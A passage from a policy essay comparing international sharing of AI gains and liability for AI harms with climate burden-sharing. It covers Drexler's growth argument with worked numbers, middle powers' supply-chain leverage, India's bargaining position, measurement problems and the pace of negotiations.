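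Several proposals offer countries a share of the benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a global moratorium and a shared research institution whose benefits would go to all signatories. Belfield suggests that members of an American-led partnership could use its frontier model, directly or through a licensed company in their own country. Under both proposals, a country must join to benefit, but a country deciding whether to join would still want to know its share.

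### Who would owe compensation for harm?

Historical responsibility seems easiest to apply when an AI system does identifiable damage. At the Barbados summit, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether a leading AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica, Mottley said yes, and wanted governments to buy a model only on the condition that they could cut it off in an emergency. Her answer applies ordinary liability, under which a particular company pays for a particular loss and nobody has to calculate a national share.

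Several parties may contribute to the same AI harm. Suppose a company in North trains a model, a company in Middle runs it on its servers, and a criminal in South uses it to rob a bank there. If the developer is responsible, compensation comes from North. If the operator is responsible, it comes from Middle, and if the user is, South receives no foreign compensation. Climate negotiators face the same problem when one country makes steel for another, but they at least have an agreed unit of harm, the tonne of carbon dioxide.

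Responsibility for diffuse losses would be harder to assign. If automation abroad destroys South's call-centre industry, thousands of companies will have contributed by buying the software, and many of South's own people may benefit from cheaper services. A formula could charge countries in proportion to their AI capacity, so that for every 100 units of loss North paid 80, Middle 18 and South 2. It would treat a model that designs medicines the same as one that helps criminals, and it would assume that South should be compensated for competition, which countries do not normally owe one another.

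Developers would find it hard to plead ignorance, the usual defence of early emitters. Guterres pointed out in September that a growing number of the people building AI were warning about its risks. But rich countries have refused to accept liability for climate damage, where cause and effect are much better established, and they are unlikely to accept it more readily for AI. A court could still hold a company liable under national law.

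Compensation after the event would do little for the worst dangers, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that developers might also owe payment for exposing other people to risk, whether or not harm follows. On this view South could ask for money now, much as an insurer charges a premium before an accident. The premium should depend on how dangerous each project is, and AI capacity is a poor guide to that. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but a careless laboratory in Middle with 1 per cent of the world's chips could create more danger than a careful one in North with 20 per cent.

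## How dividing AI gains differs from dividing an emissions budget

The gains from AI could grow for decades, whereas an emissions budget only shrinks, so countries might be less inclined to fight over AI's gains. But AI's owners can keep those gains from other countries, while nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate.

### Would a thousandfold gain stop the fighting?

Drexler (2018) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a reasonable share of a vast total is nearly as good as all of it. If two parties each hold half a unit of resources, and the total grows by 50 per cent, a party left with 10 per cent of the new total falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with 10 per cent has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler adds that trying to take everything risks a conflict in which everyone loses, so each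 party should seek a division that the others find reasonably fair.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Either country might get more from a smaller share of a safely developed economy than it could expect from winning a contest. People also become more cautious as they grow richer, and will give up a larger fraction of their wealth to avoid a catastrophe.

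How far growth reduces the reward for greed depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income is worth the same. On that assumption, taking 90 per cent of the total instead of 50 is worth an extra 0.59 log units whether the total is one unit or a thousand, so growth does not reduce the reward.

Drexler acknowledges a limit of the logarithmic model in a note to a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Most people with $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 instead than about getting $200 million rather than $100 million, but the model values both differences equally. His argument works best if extra wealth loses value faster than the model assumes. This is plausible for people who want houses and holidays, but less so for governments that want armies.

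We can test the argument on North, which starts with an income of 60. North gets 80 per cent of the AI gain if countries share it by present capacity, and 10 per cent if they share it equally per head:

| Total AI gain | North's income, shared by capacity | North's income, shared per head | Value to North of the better rule | Value to North of the gain under the worse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
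| 1,000 | 860 | 160 | 1.68 log units | 0.98 log units |
| 100,000 | 80,060 | 10,060 | 2.07 log units | 5.12 log units |

With a gain of 1,000, North cares more about which rule applies than about having the smaller gain at all. With a gain of 100,000, the smaller gain is worth about two and a half times as much to North as the difference between the rules. That difference has grown slightly, from 1.68 to 2.07, and is small only relative to the gain from agreeing.

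This still makes North more willing to settle. Suppose North can hold out for the capacity rule, but talks may then collapse and nobody would gain anything. Holding out is worthwhile if the risk of collapse is below 63 per cent when there are 1,000 units to divide, but only if it is below 29 per cent when there are 100,000.

The calculation assumes that North needs an agreement to get the gain. If North can build and sell AI without one, it gets roughly what the capacity rule would give it anyway and loses little by refusing to share. Growth therefore makes an agreement easier to reach only if failing to reach one would harm the leader, for example by leading to a war or a dangerous race.

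Drexler also assumes that countries make one decision about the whole expansion, and he admits that a series of smaller decisions would be different. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. Even at 30 per cent it takes 26 years, and governments that renegotiated every five years would see less than a fourfold increase each time. The dispute over shares would still look large in each round.

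### Growth and relative power

Under equal sharing of the 100,000 units, North becomes 168 times richer, but its share of the three countries' income falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. A government that mainly wants its people to live well should welcome this result, while one that wants to remain the strongest power would consider it very bad. A larger gain, shared equally, would reduce North's share further.

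Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He thinks countries could build defences strong enough that a richer neighbour could not harm them, but says the idea needs more study. Until such defences exist, a leading state has reason to worry about what others would do with their share of the gains.

This worry could obstruct even cooperation on safety, which should benefit everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a leading state may refuse to work with a rival if the work could help the rival catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would be better off cooperating than racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But it also argues that any realistic commitment is unlikely to change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. A promise of future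 payments would be even weaker, because a state that falls behind might have no way to collect them.

Climate negotiators also worried about rivals. The United States, for example, complained about China's exemption. But emission rights mostly affect costs and trade, whereas a share of advanced AI could also change the military balance. This makes it harder to agree on sharing AI, especially the most capable models or the chips needed to train them.

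### What can countries without frontier AI bargain with?

Large emitters cannot keep the benefits of their cuts to themselves. When North burns less coal, the climate improves for South too. North also needs others to act, because Middle and South together emit as much as the whole cap allows. Those two can credibly threaten not to cut, because refusing saves them money, at least for a while.

With AI, North can withhold the benefit, and a country that refuses to buy AI mostly hurts itself. A government can easily restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched the models off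 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered too minor to justify the order. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use one of the models again, and general access returned at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order was meant to protect security rather than keep the profits at home, but other countries still lost access without being consulted.

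Middle powers have some leverage, because even the United States cannot produce AI alone. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) examines the options of these countries, such as Japan, Canada and the members of the European Union, which have substantial economies but trail the United States and China in AI. The best-known bottleneck is in the Netherlands, where ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip. Japan and South Korea supply memory, wafers and other essential materials.

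Raw materials matter too, but a country that mines them may have less influence than one that refines them. Siyi Liu notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) that China produces the most raw silicon but relies on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69 per cent of what it uses.

Energy could become another source of influence. Chatham House thinks energy may be the main constraint on AI by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the electricity data centres need. However, several countries can host data centres, so a company that dislikes one government's terms can go to another.

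Countries that use these advantages as threats may lose them. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their supplies to apply pressure, partly because the United States could respond by restricting the processors and cloud services they need.

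Even when control of a bottleneck gives a country bargaining power, the poorest countries may not benefit. Suppose North's gain would fall from 800 to 300 without a machine that only Middle makes. Middle can then demand up to 500 units for the machine. South has nothing that North cannot replace, so it has no leverage to demand a share.

### India as a test

India is a good test of whether a poorer country can influence the terms. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that India can, partly because of its role in climate policy. At the 2015 Paris conference, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that developing countries needed the remaining carbon space to grow and that rich countries should make the largest cuts. The paper concludes that India's insistence made a big difference to the agreement, which kept the principle of common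 but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR).

India probably deserves less of the credit than this suggests, because the United States and China had already agreed on a version of the principle a year earlier. More importantly, India had influence in Paris because it was the world's third-largest emitter and planned to burn more coal, so no climate agreement could work for long without India. By contrast, the United States and China can produce most of the gains from AI whether or not India approves of how they divide them.

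India does have other things to offer. Abungu and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft each planned data centres there with more than a gigawatt of capacity, and that Indian developers contributed 24 per cent of AI projects on the software platform GitHub and American developers 14 per cent. India, Kenya and Uganda also supply workers who label data and judge AI answers. But developers can emigrate, companies can build elsewhere, and AI may take over some of the judging. Labellers in Kenya earned only about $13 to $16 a day, which suggests they had little bargaining power.

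India's customers may give it more leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe the country as the largest open market for technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India could demand local computing power or access to frontier models as a condition of letting these companies operate. Its threat to shut them out is stronger than most because they would lose a great many users. But Indian users would also lose the products, and smaller countries don't have such a large market to offer.

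Poorer countries can also offer or withhold legitimacy. Abungu and colleagues argue that excluding them would anger influential people in rich countries, many of which have large immigrant communities. In the climate talks, though, poor countries' complaints did not make rich ones accept a rule for who must pay.

India's position is stronger when countries negotiate limits on dangerous AI, because the agreement would fail if developers could move risky training to a country that had not accepted the limits, much as a climate agreement fails if emissions move elsewhere. India could therefore ask for a share of the gains in return for inspecting its data centres and enforcing the rules. A country can bargain this way only if somebody there could plausibly build or run dangerous systems.

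Countries can also play the United States and China against each other. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests siding with China if the United States denies them frontier AI. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, a US supply-chain partnership with 24 signatories, and the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. But according to Brookings, Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives. It is unclear whether the department sent it.

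In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier AI themselves and wants them to bargain for imports. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that these countries can still compete in putting AI to use. Tom Reed cites Leicht's estimate that building a frontier model together would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years, plus another $100 billion for each six months of delay. The South could not credibly threaten to do this, and even Europe would find it hard.

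### Private owners and models that can be copied

Unlike the atmosphere, models and chips have legal owners, so a government that wants to share the gains has to tax, buy or regulate somebody's property. This makes agreement harder, because the owners can use courts and lobbyists to resist, and their governments usually want to keep the tax revenue.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) as a possible limit on the owners' claims. It gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but it also protects creators' interests and does not explain how to balance the two. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes governing AI as a global commons, with many overlapping institutions instead of one central authority. Making AI a commons in law would require the consent of the states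 with the most to lose.

Ownership makes money easier to collect. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares AI profits with oil revenue, part of which Norway, Alaska and others invest in permanent public funds. The United States could pay for a similar fund through capital gains taxes or a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a public wealth fund. But an American AI fund would probably belong to Americans, just as Norway's oil money belongs to Norway.

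An AI model is easier to share than an emissions budget because North and South can both run copies of it. Brookings notes that other countries can obtain Chinese models close to the frontier very cheaply, because the developers let anyone download them. South can benefit from these models without a treaty or a transfer from North. It still has to compete for the chips and electricity to run them. The owners of the best models also have commercial and security reasons not to release them.

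### No equivalent of the tonne

AI gains have no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, in which a government can estimate emissions from how much coal, oil and gas people burn. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that even the words "benefits" and "sharing" are contested, since sharing may mean dependence on a foreign supplier.

Profit is one possible measure of the gains from AI. Suppose a company makes a $10 billion profit from a service in North and gives a free version to farmers in South, who harvest an extra $10 billion of crops. Measured by profit, only North has gained, although incomes in both have risen by $10 billion. Token counts would not measure the gains either, because a model can use as many tokens to write jokes as to design a medicine.

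Negotiators could instead count inputs such as chips, which are easier to check. But better software can produce larger gains from the same chips, so a formula based on chips would soon miss some of the gains it was meant to share. Any measure of gain also needs a baseline, which would raise the same problems as in the climate proposals. An agreement that leaves the gain undefined may be easier to sign, but countries would have difficulty showing that anybody had broken it.

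### Fewer leaders, and a total nobody knows

The 198 parties to the climate convention rely heavily on blocs to negotiate, whereas a deal on frontier AI could begin with two governments and a handful of companies. Brookings cites South Korean government figures that credit the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with 8. Five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026.

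Such a small group should find it easier to negotiate and to check who is complying. But its members also have the most to give up, and South, which is outside the group, cannot veto their decisions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) adds that those with power over AI hold different kinds of it and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. The American government can block exports, for example, but it needs companies to build the models. Concentration therefore makes it easier for the leaders to agree with each other, but not necessarily to agree to share with anyone else.

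Uncertainty about the size of the gains also has mixed effects. Scientists can estimate the emissions budget within a range, whereas AI profits could disappoint investors or exceed anything in history. Resources notes that most major AI companies were not yet profitable, although some of their leaders have speculated about almost limitless wealth. But while nobody knows who the winners will be, companies can make a promise like the Windfall Clause at little cost.

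Governments can deal with an unknown total by agreeing on percentages. If they promise South a fixed 20 units, that is 2 per cent of a gain of 1,000 but only 0.02 per cent of a gain of 100,000. A promise of 2 per cent would give South 2,000 units in the second case. Climate donors have preferred fixed sums, partly because they want to know what they will owe. If they promised a percentage of AI gains, there would be no limit on what they might owe, though the amount would grow only as they became richer.

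### Speed

The Paris Agreement came twenty years after the first UN climate conference, and AI is changing too quickly for negotiations to take that long. Besides using up time, as climate talks use up the emissions budget, a delay lets the leaders in AI gain customers, data and money, so the countries asking for a share have less to bargain with later.

Europe has already had trouble keeping up. According to Brookings, the European Commission announced a plan for large AI computing centres in February 2025 but didn't open the tender until July 2026. At Stanford HAI's estimated growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, world AI computing capacity would have grown about sixfold between those dates. Brookings warns that members could spend years arguing over who hosts and profits from such projects while American and Chinese platforms become too deeply embedded to replace.

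Rapid change also makes it hard to choose when to act. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments can change course easily but know little about a technology's effects. By the time they know more, changing course has become hard. Governments could agree early on what percentage of AI gains to share and leave the details until they know what there is to share, but only if somebody has the authority to settle them later.

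The speed of AI development may make an agreement easier to reach in one respect. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who are not yet born, so voters have only a weak reason to pay for cuts now. AI could bring large gains or serious harm within a few years, so the people negotiating an agreement could expect to live to see its results.

### How useful is the climate comparison?

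*Resources* describes the comparison between AI and climate change as instructive and calls AI "climate change on steroids", because both pose global and possibly irreversible risks but those from AI may arrive much sooner. It borrows an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote in 2014 that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong climate policy. That argument is a good reason to limit dangerous AI, but it does not give anyone a claim to AI profits.

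In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) wants governments to begin acting on AI before scientists reach a firm consensus, as governments did with climate change. He also blames Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify. The dispute over whether China counts as a developing country continued after Kyoto. In 2023 the U.S. House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

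Perlo considers the analogy between climate and AI imperfect. The AI race involves sharper fears about national security, and climate policy has no equivalent of the concentration of advanced chips. India, Russia and Brazil are large emitters, but he thinks they are unlikely to dominate AI. These differences matter most for sharing gains, because they make the leaders less willing to share and other countries less able to insist on it.

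*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prefers the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, as a model. It attributes the treaty's success to clear science, substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial help for developing countries. Governments could copy the financial help, but researchers still disagree about the dangers of AI, and countries have no harmless substitute for frontier models. The paper also warns that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

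*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* expresses more confidence that climate principles will transfer to AI. It proposes assigning duties according to a country's development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and using the threat of reputational damage to discourage violations. This adds a third criterion to the two in the climate convention, again without saying how much each should count. Reputational damage is also the main penalty for missing climate pledges, and many governments have been willing to miss theirs.

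Drexler's argument implies a more basic objection to the comparison, since he thinks AI could make fighting over a fixed total unnecessary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* disputes that kind of optimism, arguing that vested interests still block the replacement of fossil fuels even though the technology already exists. The history of solar power supports both views. Cheap panels have spread to countries that never received the climate finance they asked for, and freely available AI models might spread the same way. But panel buyers did not need a foreign government's continuing permission to use them, whereas AI users might.
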